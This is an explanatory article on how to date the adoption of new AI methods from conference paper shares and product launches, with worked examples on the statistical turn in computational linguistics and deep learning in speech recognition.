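# How fast AI fields switched methods, measured by conference papers and product launches

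## Three dates and how they are measured

After a new method in artificial intelligence (AI) beats the old one, researchers still have to adopt it in their own work, and companies have to build it into products the public uses. The dates of published papers and product launches give evidence of how long each switch takes. Readers can use these dates to check claims that AI changes very fast, or more slowly than the headlines suggest.

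Early programs for translating text or recognising speech ran on rules that people wrote by hand. A translation program had a dictionary and a grammar, and people had to add a rule for every exception. Learned methods replace the rules with examples. A programmer collects, say, a million sentences with their translations, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the system until its output comes close to the examples. For decades, people still chose the features for most learned systems. Features are the properties of the input that the algorithm can use, such as the direction of edges in a photograph. A neural network is a learned system made of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the result on. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of these units, which find their own features in the data.

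Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test data with known answers and an agreed scoring method. Some fields also hold yearly contests called shared tasks, such as WMT for machine translation, in which teams run their systems on the same test data.

The results come out mainly at yearly conferences, where reviewers select full papers much as journal editors do in other fields. Küll (2022), in *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset*, found that, of the fields compared, only computer science and engineering publish more in conferences than in journals, though the preference is shrinking. Conference publishing makes measurement easier because each conference releases one batch of reviewed papers a year, on a known date.

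### The dates and the lags

The lag starts at the decisive result, the first published result in which the new method clearly beats the best old method on a test the field accepts. Analysts have to judge what counts as a clear win and which tests the field accepts. For example, a neural network might win on a small benchmark that few specialists care about, then win the field's main contest three years later. Measuring from the first win makes the lag three years longer. No formula settles which result to use, so the analyst has to name the chosen one and defend it.

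The researchers' date is the majority date, the first year in which a method's paper share passes 50 percent. The paper share is the percentage of papers at a venue in one year that use the method. It can be calculated over the whole venue or only over the papers on one task, and the analyst must state which. A method can take over object recognition while papers on other topics at the same vision conference, such as camera geometry, keep using their existing methods.

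The measured date of a switch can depend on which conference is counted. The pioneers of deep learning founded ICLR for their own subject, so deep-learning papers would be a majority there from the start. The switch can be measured at ICML and NeurIPS, which are older and cover machine learning more generally. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compared keywords in abstracts from the three conferences and found that ICML and NeurIPS took up ICLR's topics only gradually.

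On the product side there are two dates. First launch is when a widely used product first served real users with the new method, even for part of its traffic. Full replacement is when the new method handled nearly all of the traffic. The three main lags run between the decisive result, the majority date and first launch:

- result-to-majority lag = majority date − decisive result
- result-to-launch lag = first launch − decisive result
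- majority-to-launch lag = first launch − majority date

The result-to-launch lag is the sum of the result-to-majority and majority-to-launch lags. A negative majority-to-launch lag means the public had the method before most researchers in the field were publishing with it. The result-to-majority lag can also be negative, if a field gradually adopts a method before anyone has a clear win with it.

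### From counts of papers to a date

If k of the n papers use the method, the share is s = k/n, and its standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. In an invented example, the field of automatic reading of old handwriting has one conference at the end of every June. The decisive result appears there in 2010, which is 2010.5 in decimal years.

| Conference | Papers on the task (n) | Papers using the new method (k) | Share | Standard error |
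|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 60 | 6 | 10% | 3.9 points |
| June 2012 | 75 | 15 | 20% | 4.6 points |
| June 2013 | 80 | 32 | 40% | 5.5 points |
| June 2014 | 100 | 66 | 66% | 4.7 points |
| June 2015 | 120 | 96 | 80% | 3.7 points |
| June 2016 | 140 | 126 | 90% | 2.5 points |

Reading all 80 papers from June 2013 gives the 40 percent share exactly, apart from classification mistakes. The standard error then describes, more loosely, how much the share might have differed if chance had sent a slightly different mix of papers to the conference. If an analyst labels only a random sample of the papers, the standard error measures sampling error in the usual way, with n as the sample size. For a sample of 80, two standard errors either side of 40 percent give a range of 29 to 51 percent, which does not quite rule out a majority already in June 2013.

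The share passed 50 percent between two conferences, and linear interpolation between them gives the majority date. If the shares are s1 at time t1 and s2 at the next conference, at t2, that date is t1 + (t2 − t1)(0.5 − s1)/(s2 − s1). Here it is 2013.5 + 0.10/0.26 = 2013.88, or mid-November 2013. Raising or lowering the 2013 share by one standard error moves the date by one to two months, which is acceptable.

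Interpolation uses two conferences and ignores the rest. To use them all, and to measure how drawn out the change was, analysts fit a logistic curve, the S-shape that turns up in studies of how new technologies spread:

s(t) = L/(1 + exp(−r(t − t50)))

L is the ceiling the share approaches, r is the steepness, and t50 is the time when the curve reaches half of L. The curve reaches 10 percent of L when exp(−r(t − t50)) = 9, which is ln(9)/r before t50. By symmetry, it reaches 90 percent of L the same amount of time after t50. The 10-to-90 percent width is therefore 2 ln(9)/r = ln(81)/r, or about 4.39/r. Some writers use 15 to 85 percent instead, which gives a width about a fifth shorter for the same curve, so widths can be compared only when they use the same percentages.

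With L set to 1, ln(s/(1 − s)) equals r(t − t50), which is a straight line in time. Fitting this line to the six invented shares by ordinary least squares gives r = 0.90 per year and t50 = 2013.95. This majority date is less than a month later than the interpolated one, and the width is about 4.9 years.

When the ceiling L is between 0.5 and 1, the majority date is later than t50, at t50 − ln(2L − 1)/r. With L at 0.8 and the same steepness, the gap is about seven months. When L is 0.5 or less, there is no majority date.

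The curve is unreliable while a change is still under way. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of how new transport technologies spread, points out that nobody can determine the timescale of a logistic change until the data run past its midpoint. Suppose only the first three conferences in the invented field have taken place. A curve with a ceiling of 100 percent and a width of 4.9 years passes within four percentage points of all three shares, but so does a curve with a ceiling of 50 percent and a width of 3.2 years, on which the new method never wins a majority.

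The result-to-majority lag is 2013.88 − 2010.5 = 3.4 years. If a company launches a handwriting reader based on the new method in mid-March 2013 (2013.2), the result-to-launch lag is 2.7 years and the majority-to-launch lag is −0.7 years.

### Deciding which papers use the method

This assumes we know which 32 of the 80 papers use the method. Precision and recall measure how well a classifier identifies them. Precision is the fraction of the papers it marks that use the method, and recall is the fraction of the papers using the method that it marks.

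Searching titles for keywords is the easiest way to classify papers. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) traced title phrases through the ACL Anthology, the online archive of papers on computational linguistics, and found that "statistical machine" (as in statistical machine translation) rose in the early 2000s, then fell as "neural machine" rose. Title counts are good for dating when a method was in fashion, but poor for dating when most papers used it, because titles seldom mention tools that aren't a paper's main subject.

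Searching abstracts finds more papers than searching titles. *D3* (2022), a dataset of computer science publications, contains 90 papers from the 2021 ACL conference with "bert" in the abstract. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Calculating the share of papers that mention it also requires the total number of papers from that conference.

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, used a language model to look for AI methods in the abstracts of about 347,500 articles from the journal PLOS ONE, and then in the methods sections of the same articles. The share of articles using AI was 2.1 percent based on abstracts and 7.6 percent based on methods sections, though the researchers did not measure how many false positives the methods-section search produced. They regard the two series as consistent over time because both grow, but the two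 grow at different rates. Between the years up to 2019 and the years 2020 to 2024, the share based on abstracts rose fourfold, from 1.1 to 4.6 percent, while the share based on methods sections little more than doubled, from 5.6 to 12.4 percent. AI use therefore appears to grow nearly twice as fast when measured from abstracts.

When an idea becomes common knowledge, people may stop crediting it, which sociologists of science call obliteration by incorporation. At a conference where everyone trains neural networks, an abstract may well not mention them. Castro-Torres and colleagues expected to see this effect in PLOS ONE, but found that mentions of AI grew faster in abstracts than in full texts, presumably because AI was still new to most of the journal's fields. The effect is probably stronger at AI conferences. It would make the number of abstracts mentioning a method fall some years after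 the majority date, and a curve fitted to that count would have too low a ceiling.

Searching full texts has the opposite problem, because it also counts papers that mention a method without using it. *Usage frequency and application variety of research methods* (2026), on library and information science, rejects rule-based searching for this reason. In AI the mention is usually a baseline, an existing method whose score authors print beside their own for comparison. A paper on neural translation will often report the score of an older statistical system, and a full-text count records the paper under both methods. Early in a switch, defenders of the old method run the new one as a comparison, which inflates its share. Later, the old method still appears in results tables after people have stopped building with it. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a review of how software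 researchers use large language models in their own studies, dealt with this by searching the full text of every paper except its references, then examining each hit.

Citations of a landmark paper are ambiguous in the same way. In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016) labelled the purpose of 1,969 citations in language-processing papers. Of these, 1,021 were for background, 344 were for comparison or contrast, and only 365, fewer than one in five, were for using the cited work's data or methods. *Why Did You Not Compare With That?* (2022) reviews several schemes for sorting citations this way, some of which come close to isolating the baselines. But the sorting is error-prone. The program that Jurgens and colleagues trained to do it scored 0.59 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

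Diagrams can also show when a field adopted a method. Researchers who design a neural network usually include a diagram of it in their paper, which takes more work than mentioning a method or citing a paper. In *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019), Yang, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,651 hand-labelled figures and ran it over 60,000 figures from computer science papers. Mentions of neural networks in abstracts rose steadily from 2012 to 2014, as did citations of AlexNet, the network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. The number of diagrams did not rise until 2015. Yang and colleagues interpreted the gap as the time between talking about a method and adopting it.

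That is a plausible reading, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The classifier had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.83 on a test set with only 52 real network diagrams, and it tended to mistake flow charts for networks. Yang and colleagues also plotted numbers of diagrams, not shares of papers. They found that citations of two other landmark papers rose about two years after the diagrams, but one of those papers, on the network ResNet, only reached a conference in 2016, so the delay may reflect its publication date rather than citation habits. Diagrams also miss some uses of a method, because a paper that uses a standard network doesn't need a diagram of it.

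Old words with new meanings are a problem for every keyword method. Zhu, Xu and Rudzicz (2020), in *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field*, measured which words appeared near each other in 37,464 AI papers from 2007 to 2016. "Deep" moved away from "rigorous" and towards "neural", with a visible step in 2012. A search for "deep" would therefore pick up some papers from 2008 that were thorough but entirely traditional. "Neural network" is a bigger problem because the phrase is decades older than deep learning. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020) found neural networks among the largest topics at machine-learning venues between 1987 and 2000. They then lost ground while support vector machines, a rival learning method, were popular, and recovered later. A keyword count starting in 1990 would therefore show the new method rising, declining and rising again.

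Reading the papers by hand is the best method available for a few hundred papers, but it is not error-free. Castro-Torres and colleagues gave each of 911 abstracts to three coders, who agreed on whether the methods were AI in 75.4 percent of cases. The disputes were often about what counts as AI. Elastic net regularisation, a refinement of ordinary regression, is one borderline case. Coders have to settle such cases in writing before they start, or the share of papers counted as AI will depend on who read them.

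Recent work has largely replaced keyword rules with labelling by a language model. *LINEAGE* (2026) tested both on 230 hand-labelled papers, sorting them into new methods, benchmarks and surveys, and the keyword rules did much worse than a model that read only titles and abstracts. Castro-Torres and colleagues had a model first copy out the sentences on method and then classify the methods named there. It reached a precision of 83.0 percent and a recall of 96.2 percent against the labels their coders agreed on. Its typical mistakes were reviews that discuss AI without using it, and lookalike terms such as "artificial limb". *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026) uses a prompt that requires a yes or no on whether the paper uses deep learning, along with a supporting passage, so a person can check the evidence without reading the whole paper.

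A keyword search's error rates can be used to work out how far such errors shift a date. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) compared a search for 203 AI terms in titles, abstracts and author keywords with a language model's reading of the full texts, for 121,533 papers that acknowledged a supercomputing facility. A hand check of 200 papers the model had marked as using AI confirmed 195 of them. Against the model's reading, the keyword search had a precision of 79.4 percent and a recall of 62.1 percent, and it wrongly marked 2.1 percent of the papers that did not use AI. If R is the recall, F is the rate of wrongly marked papers and s is the true share of papers that use AI, the keyword search will give a share of Rs + F(1 − s).

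With the error rates measured among supercomputer users across all the sciences, a true share of 50 percent appears as 32 percent, and the count reaches 50 percent only when the true share is 80 percent. In the invented field, that happens in June 2015, more than a year and a half after the real majority date, and the majority-to-launch lag changes from −0.7 to −2.3 years only because of missed papers. These error rates will not apply exactly to an AI conference, and the PLOS ONE figures suggest that recall by abstract improves as a method spreads. Still, an analyst can hand-label a few hundred papers from the conference to estimate recall (R) and the false-positive rate (F) there, then calculate the true share as s = (observed share − F)/(R − F).

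### Submission dates and launch announcements

NeurIPS usually takes submissions in May for a meeting in December, and CVPR, the main computer vision conference, takes them in November for a meeting in June. Papers at both therefore appear about seven months after submission, and a method's share of papers at a June conference reflects what researchers were doing the previous autumn.

If submissions to the handwriting conference close at the end of December, dating papers by submission moves the majority from 2013.88 to 2013.38 and shrinks the majority-to-launch lag from −0.7 to −0.2 years. The result-to-majority lag stays at 3.4 years as long as the decisive result also moves back six months. If that result first came out as a contest score or a preprint (a draft posted online before review), it has its own public date, and the two dates no longer move together. The delay between submission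 and the conference also limits how fast a field can appear to react. Researchers who first heard of the decisive result at the June 2010 meeting could submit in December at the earliest, so their response could not appear before June 2011.

Product dates usually come from company announcements. A launch announcement is good evidence that some real users were receiving output from the new system by the announced date. The company may have tested the system on part of its traffic for months beforehand, so the announced date is the latest possible date of first launch.

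A product's first launch with a new method can be far from full replacement of the old one. A translation service may switch one language and leave a hundred on the old system, and a search engine may run a new model on a tenth of its queries. The number of languages switched doesn't show how many users have moved, because a handful of languages can carry most of the traffic. Full replacement needs its own evidence, which is harder to find because companies have little reason to publicise the day they switch an old system off. Often an analyst can only give a range, from the last sign of the old system to the first statement that the new one handles everything.

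Some announcements credit "AI" or "machine learning" without naming the model, which could use the method behind the decisive result or one ten years older. Unless a technical paper or an engineer's account identifies the system, the date counts only as a possible first launch.

For example, the handwriting reader launched in March 2013 might have worked in only one language, with the company moving the last of its traffic to the new method in September 2015 (2015.7). Compared with the researchers' majority date of November 2013, the public would be 0.7 years ahead measured by first launch and 1.8 years behind measured by full replacement.

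## From rules to statistics in computational linguistics, 1988 to 2006

The earliest switch of method that researchers have traced year by year took place in computational linguistics, the study of how computers can process human language. Until the late 1980s, most people in the field worked with hand-written rules. A grammar might contain the rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A parser, a program that works out the structure of sentences, applied many such rules to its input. Translation systems added transfer rules, which turned a structure in one language into a structure in the other. An English-to-French rule might move most adjectives after their nouns.

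The rule-based approach has trouble with ambiguity. Lee's *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* gives the example "Copy the local patient files to disk", where either the patients or the files could be local. Someone has to supply the knowledge that settles each such case. The National Academies' *Voice Communication Between Humans and Machines* (1994) describes an informal 1990 test on news-agency sentences of 13 words or fewer. Most of the parsers, which were among the best in the United States, failed on more than 60 percent of the sentences.

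### IBM's translation system

Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1988), in *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*, brought a different method to the COLING conference in Budapest. They worked at IBM, whose speech group had already built recognisers on the same arithmetic. To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that is most probable given f. By Bayes' theorem, that is the e with the highest value of

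Pr(e) × Pr(f | e)

Pr(e) is the language model, the probability that someone would write e in English. Pr(f | e) is the translation model, the probability that a translator would turn e into f. The translation model favours sentences with the right words, and the language model favours sentences with a sensible word order.

The language model predicts each word from the one or two words before it. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) tested how well such a crude model could capture word order. They cut up 38 English sentences of fewer than 11 words and had the program put the words back in order. It restored 24 sentences exactly and reordered another eight without changing their meaning. The researchers had no doubt that the results would have been worse for longer sentences.

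The translation model has three kinds of parameter: the probability that an English word becomes a given French word, the number of French words it produces, and where in the sentence they go. IBM estimated these from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which by law appear in both languages and gave about three million sentence pairs. Nobody had marked which words matched, so the program started by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It then calculated the probability of each possible matching, re-estimated the parameters from the matchings weighted by those probabilities, and repeated the process.

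One experiment used 40,000 sentence pairs to estimate about 81 million parameters. The model translated "the" as "le" with probability 0.61 and "la" with probability 0.18, both standard translations. The most likely translation of "hear" was "bravo", because English-speaking members of the Canadian Parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

Researchers later brought some linguistics back into statistical systems. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) describes a French-to-English system, then in its fifth year, that learned from 2.2 million sentence pairs. The model would have had to learn "speaks" and "parle" separately from "speak" and "parlent", so the IBM team converted both languages to a simplified intermediate form before training, much as transfer systems did. Most people would call Candide statistical,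 so a yes-or-no count of statistical papers would not show its use of linguistics.

### Counting the papers

The most usable counts come from an unpublished 1998 talk by Julia Hirschberg. *Quantifying the shift towards empirical methods* (Sampson 2005) reports the main numbers. Hirschberg counted papers on corpus-based research, which works from collections of real text. The last year with no such papers was 1983. At the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference, their share rose from 12.8 percent in 1990 to 63.5 percent in 1997. In the journal *Computational Linguistics*, it rose from 15.4 to 47.4 percent over the same years.

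Linear interpolation between the two ACL meetings gives a majority date of 1995.6. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent gives 1995.9 and a 10-to-90 percent width of about 12 years. Such a curve always fits two points exactly, so the fit is not evidence that growth followed it. If the share grew unevenly, the majority could have come at any meeting from 1991 to 1997. The journal had not reached a majority by 1997 and would have done so around the start of 1998 if its trend continued.

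People in the field noticed the change earlier. Sampson recalls that in 1990, colleagues who had shown no interest in real text suddenly declared their belief in it. About one ACL paper in eight was corpus-based that year.

"Corpus-based" is also a broader category than "statistical", since it presumably includes work that tests a hand-written grammar on newspaper text. Statistical papers therefore probably became the majority somewhat later than 1995.6, if the two categories otherwise followed the same trend.

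Direct counts of statistical papers exist, but they are harder to use. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, plots two surveys of ACL meetings that Bob Moore and Fred Jelinek conducted independently and shared privately. Church had already cited both in *Has Computational Linguistics Become More Applied?*, with a chart covering 1985 to 2005. Both surveys found a dramatic rise, and their agreement is some evidence for it, since Moore and Jelinek each judged separately which papers were statistical. However, Church prints neither the yearly values nor the rules for classifying papers. The chart confirms that statistical methods prevailed, but readers can't use it to date their majority precisely enough to calculate a lag.

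Some of the relevant papers also went to a new venue instead of the ACL meeting. In 1993 Church and others started the Workshop on Very Large Corpora to make room for this kind of work, and it grew into the EMNLP conference. Counting its papers with ACL's would raise the statistical share and move the majority date earlier. ICLR causes the same problem for deep learning.

*Using the Full-text Content of Academic Articles to Identify and Evaluate Algorithm Entities* (2020) counted the algorithms named in the full text of ACL papers and found that grammars were the most prominent before 1996. Statistical learning algorithms entered the top ten in the late 1990s but dominated only after 2005, a decade after Hirschberg's majority date.

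The gap makes sense because the methods count different things. Hirschberg would count a 1994 paper that tallied word pairs in a corpus as corpus-based, but the paper might not name any algorithm. A 2001 paper that trained a parser on data would still add to the count for grammars if it mentioned them. Prominence in a list of algorithms also doesn't measure the share of papers, so "after 2005" can't be read as the date when most papers had switched.

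### What a topic model measures

Analysts who count keywords have to know the right words in advance. A topic model instead finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It ignores word order and assumes that each word in a document came from one of a fixed number of topics, each a list of words with probabilities. Fitting the model means finding the topics most likely to have produced the documents.

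Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, fitted one to about 12,500 papers from the ACL Anthology and plotted the results for 1978 to 2006. They first ran it with 100 topics and kept the 36 they found relevant. They then chose seed words for ten more topics by hand and used all 46 as the starting point for a second run. After naming the topics themselves, they calculated the strength of each one in each year as

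p(z | y) = (1/C) Σ p(z | d)

Here z is the topic, y is the year, C is the number of papers that year, and p(z | d) is the fraction of paper d that the model assigns to the topic. The sum runs over all the year's papers.

A topic's strength is the share of words that belong to it, averaged over papers. Suppose 60 of the 100 papers at a meeting use statistical methods, and a quarter of the words in each of those 60, but none in the others, belong to the topic "probabilistic models". The paper share is 60 percent, but the topic's strength is 15 percent. Hall and colleagues plotted individual topics on a scale that stops at 20 percent, so the 50 percent rule for majority dates can't apply to those topics.

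The curves can still show when a switch began. Probabilistic models began to rise around 1988, which is why Church and many others date the start to that year. The curves can also show one topic overtaking another. Hall and colleagues plotted statistical against classical machine translation and saw a change of paradigm, but they printed no yearly values, so readers have to estimate the crossing point by eye. Hall and colleagues also smoothed the curves, which spreads a sudden rise over neighbouring years and can make it seem to start a little early.

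A topic model can detect a switch long before a keyword count does, because it works even when the new method has no settled name. The most common words in the probabilistic topic include "probability", "data", "corpus" and "test", which papers used well before "statistical machine translation" rose sharply in the title counts of *The State of NLP Literature*.

Loosely defined topics also cause errors. The probabilistic topic's top words include "table", "figure" and "number", so any paper that reports measurements adds a little to the curve. "Japanese" and "Japan" are among the top ten words for classical machine translation, so some of that topic's decline may reflect a smaller share of papers on Japanese rather than a change of method.

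Uban, Caragea and Dinu (2021), in *Studying the Evolution of Scientific Topics and their Relationships*, extended the analysis to 2018 with a different rule. They counted every topic that made up more than 1 percent of a paper, which gave each paper almost 13 topics on average. This is closer to a count of papers, but with such a low threshold, a topic's presence is weak evidence of a paper's main method. On this measure, probabilistic models and statistical translation both became less popular after 2010 as neural methods spread, so their decline does not indicate a return to handwritten rules.

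### The DARPA evaluations

Hall and colleagues listed the ten papers from 1988 that scored highest on the probabilistic and classification topics. Five appeared at COLING and three at a conference on applied language processing, but only one at ACL. Six were about speech or were by people who had already published on it. Brill and Mooney (1997), in *Special Issue on Empirical Natural Language Processing*, also trace the spread of learned methods to speech research.

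DARPA, the US defence research agency, then brought the two groups together. It ran workshops on speech and natural language from 1989 to 1994 and strongly encouraged the researchers it funded to take part. It also supported shared tasks, in which researchers tested their systems on the same problem. In the Message Understanding Conferences, programs filled in templates about events described in text, and anyone who wanted to attend had to enter a system. In another task, people asked a computer aloud about flights and fares. Researchers could use the scores to compare systems that learned their rules with systems whose rules were written by hand.

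Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, traced the effect through authors instead of words. They used a topic model to assign papers to topics, and counted a paper's authors as working on any topic that made up at least a tenth of it. For each year, they recorded how many people worked on each pair of topics, then grouped the years with similar patterns. This gave four periods: 1980 to 1988, 1989 to 1994, 1995 to 2001, and 2002 to 2008. In the third, no year closely resembled any other. Hirschberg's majority date is 1995, the first year of that period, so corpus-based papers became the majority at the main conference several years before the field's authors settled into a new pattern of topics in 2002.

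Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the Anthology in 1989, 25 were speech researchers. Sixteen of them stopped publishing there after the evaluations ended, and nine stayed, mostly by moving into language processing. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the evaluations and workshops transformed the field and were its main route to probabilistic methods.

The timing and the movement of authors support Anderson and colleagues, but it is hard to establish that the government programme caused the switch to statistical methods. The 1988 papers came before the first workshop. Church points to two other causes from the same years, a collapse in AI funding that made people receptive to methods with dependable results, and a much larger supply of computer-readable text. There is also no comparison group of researchers whom the programme didn't reach. *CLICKER* (2021) objects that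 the topic groups are hard to understand, with speech recognition filed under "Government". Anderson and colleagues grouped topics by when authors entered and left them, which explains that placement, but the label makes the government's role look more like a finding than it is.

The workshops also distort any count made across the whole Anthology. *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing* (2023) found that the share of papers with speech-related words in their titles rose to about 20 percent in 1989, compared with less than 10 percent in most years. Many of those papers were already statistical. An Anthology-wide count would therefore show statistical work rising sharply in 1989 and falling back after 1994, even if the rest of the field had not changed methods. Hirschberg's count of a single conference avoids this problem.

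### Translation products

Commercial translation programs still used rules throughout the 1990s. The US Air Force had used the best-known one, SYSTRAN, since 1970. SYSTRAN also powered Babel Fish, the free web translator that the search engine AltaVista launched in 1997, and Google licensed it for its first translation service.

IBM's statistical system, Candide, did not clearly beat the rule-based system SYSTRAN in DARPA's 1993 evaluation, in which human judges scored translations from 0 to 1. Berger and colleagues report that Candide scored higher than SYSTRAN on fluency (0.580 to 0.540) but lower on adequacy, or how much of the meaning came through (0.670 to 0.743). In a 2002 evaluation by the US standards institute NIST, a statistical system that Franz Och and Hermann Ney had built at RWTH Aachen scored significantly higher than every competing research and commercial system at translating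 Chinese into English.

In 2002, two researchers from the University of Southern California founded Language Weaver, the first company to specialise in selling statistical translation. Its early customers were largely US government agencies, so its software doesn't count as a widely used product. Och moved to Google and announced on 28 April 2006 that its statistical system was live for Arabic and English. Google kept using SYSTRAN for most other languages until October 2007, when it moved the remaining ones to its own system.

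The lags depend almost entirely on the starting date:

| Starting date | Lag to ACL majority (1995.6) | Lag to first launch (2006.3) | Lag to full replacement (2007.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's first paper, August 1988 (1988.6) | 7.0 years | 17.7 years | 19.2 years |
| NIST evaluation, mid-2002 (2002.5) | −6.9 years | 3.8 years | 5.3 years |

The statistical method arrived in 1988, but IBM had not yet outperformed another system on a test the field accepted. For translation, the 2002 evaluation fits the definition of a decisive result much better. No single date works for the whole field, because tagging, parsing and translation had separate tests, and learned methods first did best on them at different times.

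The lag from majority to launch is 10.7 years from either starting point, but it compares all ACL papers with a product that only translates. The phrase "statistical machine translation" became common in titles only in the early 2000s, so statistical methods probably reached a majority of translation papers some years after 1995.6. If so, the lag between translation researchers and Google's users was shorter than 10.7 years, perhaps by half.

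## Speech recognition and speech synthesis

The statistical methods that took over computational linguistics in the 1990s came largely from speech research. Speech engineers had settled on one design for recognisers, the GMM-HMM, and kept it for about 30 years before replacing part of it with deep networks between 2009 and 2015. Researchers in speech synthesis, which turns text into speech, went to the same conferences but switched several years later.

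### How a GMM-HMM recogniser works

A recogniser cuts a recording into 10-millisecond frames and reduces each to a few dozen numbers that describe its sound. It then looks for the word sequence most likely to have produced the frames. As in IBM's translation system, it multiplies the probability of the words, from a language model, by the probability of the sound given the words. A pronunciation dictionary breaks each word into phones, the individual sounds of a language.

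The hidden Markov model (HMM) handles timing by representing each phone as a chain of three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. From one frame to the next, the model either stays in the same state or moves on. Each choice has a probability, so the same chain can match a slow speaker and a fast one. A phone also sounds different depending on its neighbours. Large systems therefore have a separate chain for each phone in each context and pool the states that sound alike, which leaves several thousand distinct states.

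The Gaussian mixture model (GMM) scores how well a frame x fits a state s:

p(x | s) = Σ c_k N_k(x)

Each N_k is a bell curve in many dimensions with its own centre and spread, and the weights c_k add up to 1. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a review by researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, describes a system with 9,304 states and 40 bell curves per state, or about 370,000 curves in all. A program called the decoder combines the scores from these curves with the other probabilities and searches for the best word sequence.

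In practice, a GMM needs input numbers that are roughly uncorrelated with each other. Neighbouring frames are strongly correlated, so the GMM gains little from them. A deep network has no such restriction. The networks that Hinton and colleagues review typically take 11 frames at once and output the probability of each state given the sound, p(s | x). The decoder needs the reverse, p(x | s), and Bayes' theorem supplies it:

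p(x | s) = p(s | x) p(x) / p(s)

The term p(x) is the same for every state, so it can't change which words the decoder chooses, and engineers drop it. They only have to divide each output of the network by p(s), the frequency of that state in the training data. The HMM, dictionary, language model and decoder can stay as they were.

Deng (2014) recalls in the talk slides *Industrial Impact of Deep Learning* that Microsoft's researchers chose the network's outputs partly to preserve the company's huge investment in decoder software. The new recognisers also depended on the old ones for training. A network could learn from a frame only after it had been labelled with its correct state, and researchers used a GMM-HMM to produce the labels. A paper on an early deep recogniser would therefore normally mention both HMMs and GMMs.

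### TIMIT, Bing and Switchboard

Vanhoucke's 2012 Google blog post, *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, dates the first proofs of concept for neural networks in speech recognition to the late 1980s and describes the next 20 years as a dry spell. According to Hinton and colleagues, the early networks had a single layer of hidden units (the units between input and output) and did not perform well enough to seriously challenge GMMs. Researchers mostly used them to supply extra features to a GMM.

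The revival began with TIMIT, a benchmark on which systems identify phones instead of words. Researchers from Toronto presented a deep network for it at a workshop in Vancouver in December 2009. Deng recalls that one invited researcher thought the workshop wasn't worth the flight, and another called the approach a crazy idea. Deng's slides list the network's error rate as 23.4 percent, compared with 24.8 percent for the best earlier system. The slides list this as an improvement of about 10 percent, but the two rates give less than 6. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes the result as only slightly better than its rival. A well-tuned GMM-HMM soon reached 21.7 percent, and networks needed a different form of input to reach 20.7 percent. TIMIT has only about three hours of training speech, and gains on it often fail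 to carry over to larger tasks.

Microsoft's researchers next tested a network on spoken queries to Bing's mobile search, after training it on 24 hours of speech. It got 69.6 percent of sentences entirely right, compared with 63.8 percent for a strong GMM-HMM, and so made 16 percent fewer sentence errors. They presented the result in May 2011 at ICASSP, a large signal-processing conference. The improvement was clear, but other groups couldn't check the comparison because the recordings came from Microsoft's own product.

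Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, is a public benchmark that speech researchers had used for years. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut the word error rate on it from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, or by a third. The word error rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Hinton and colleagues break the gain into steps:

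| System | Training speech | Word error |
|---|---|---|
| GMM-HMM | 309 hours | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 309 hours | 29.4% |
| The same, with five more frames on each side | 309 hours | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers | 309 hours | 19.6% |
| The same, after relabelling the frames | 309 hours | 18.6% |
| The same, with most weights set to zero | 309 hours | 18.5% |
| GMM-HMM with speaker adaptation and several passes | 2,000 hours | 18.6% |

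A shallow network that took one frame at a time as input did worse than the GMM, much as in the 1990s. Adding neighbouring frames improved the result by 3.7 points, and adding layers improved it by 6.1 points.

The last row is the best argument against calling this result decisive. The old method did as well as the new one when it had more than six times as much speech and combined several adapted systems. The definition requires a clear win over the best old method, so on a strict reading this was a draw. But the network needed only 309 hours of speech and a single pass over the audio, and it beat a GMM-HMM trained on the same data by nearly nine points. Few benchmarks offer a cleaner comparison, so Switchboard is the most defensible choice. Seide and colleagues presented the result at Interspeech, the main speech conference, held from 27 to 31 August 2011 (2011.7).

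Gains outside Switchboard were often smaller. Hinton and colleagues report that neural networks made 7 percent fewer word errors on broadcast news and 9 percent fewer on YouTube videos than GMM-HMMs trained on the same amount of speech. An analyst who thought Switchboard unrepresentative could reasonably date the switch later.

### Google's launch and its dates

Vanhoucke announced on 6 August 2012 that Google had launched a neural recogniser with Jelly Bean, then the latest version of its Android phone software, and that it reduced errors by over 20 percent. Hinton and colleagues report that the word error rate for Google's voice input was 16.0 percent with the best GMM system and 12.3 percent with the network, a cut of 23 percent. The network did better even though the GMM system had learned from far more than the network's 5,870 hours of speech. Google's researchers presented the work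 at a conference in September, after the launch.

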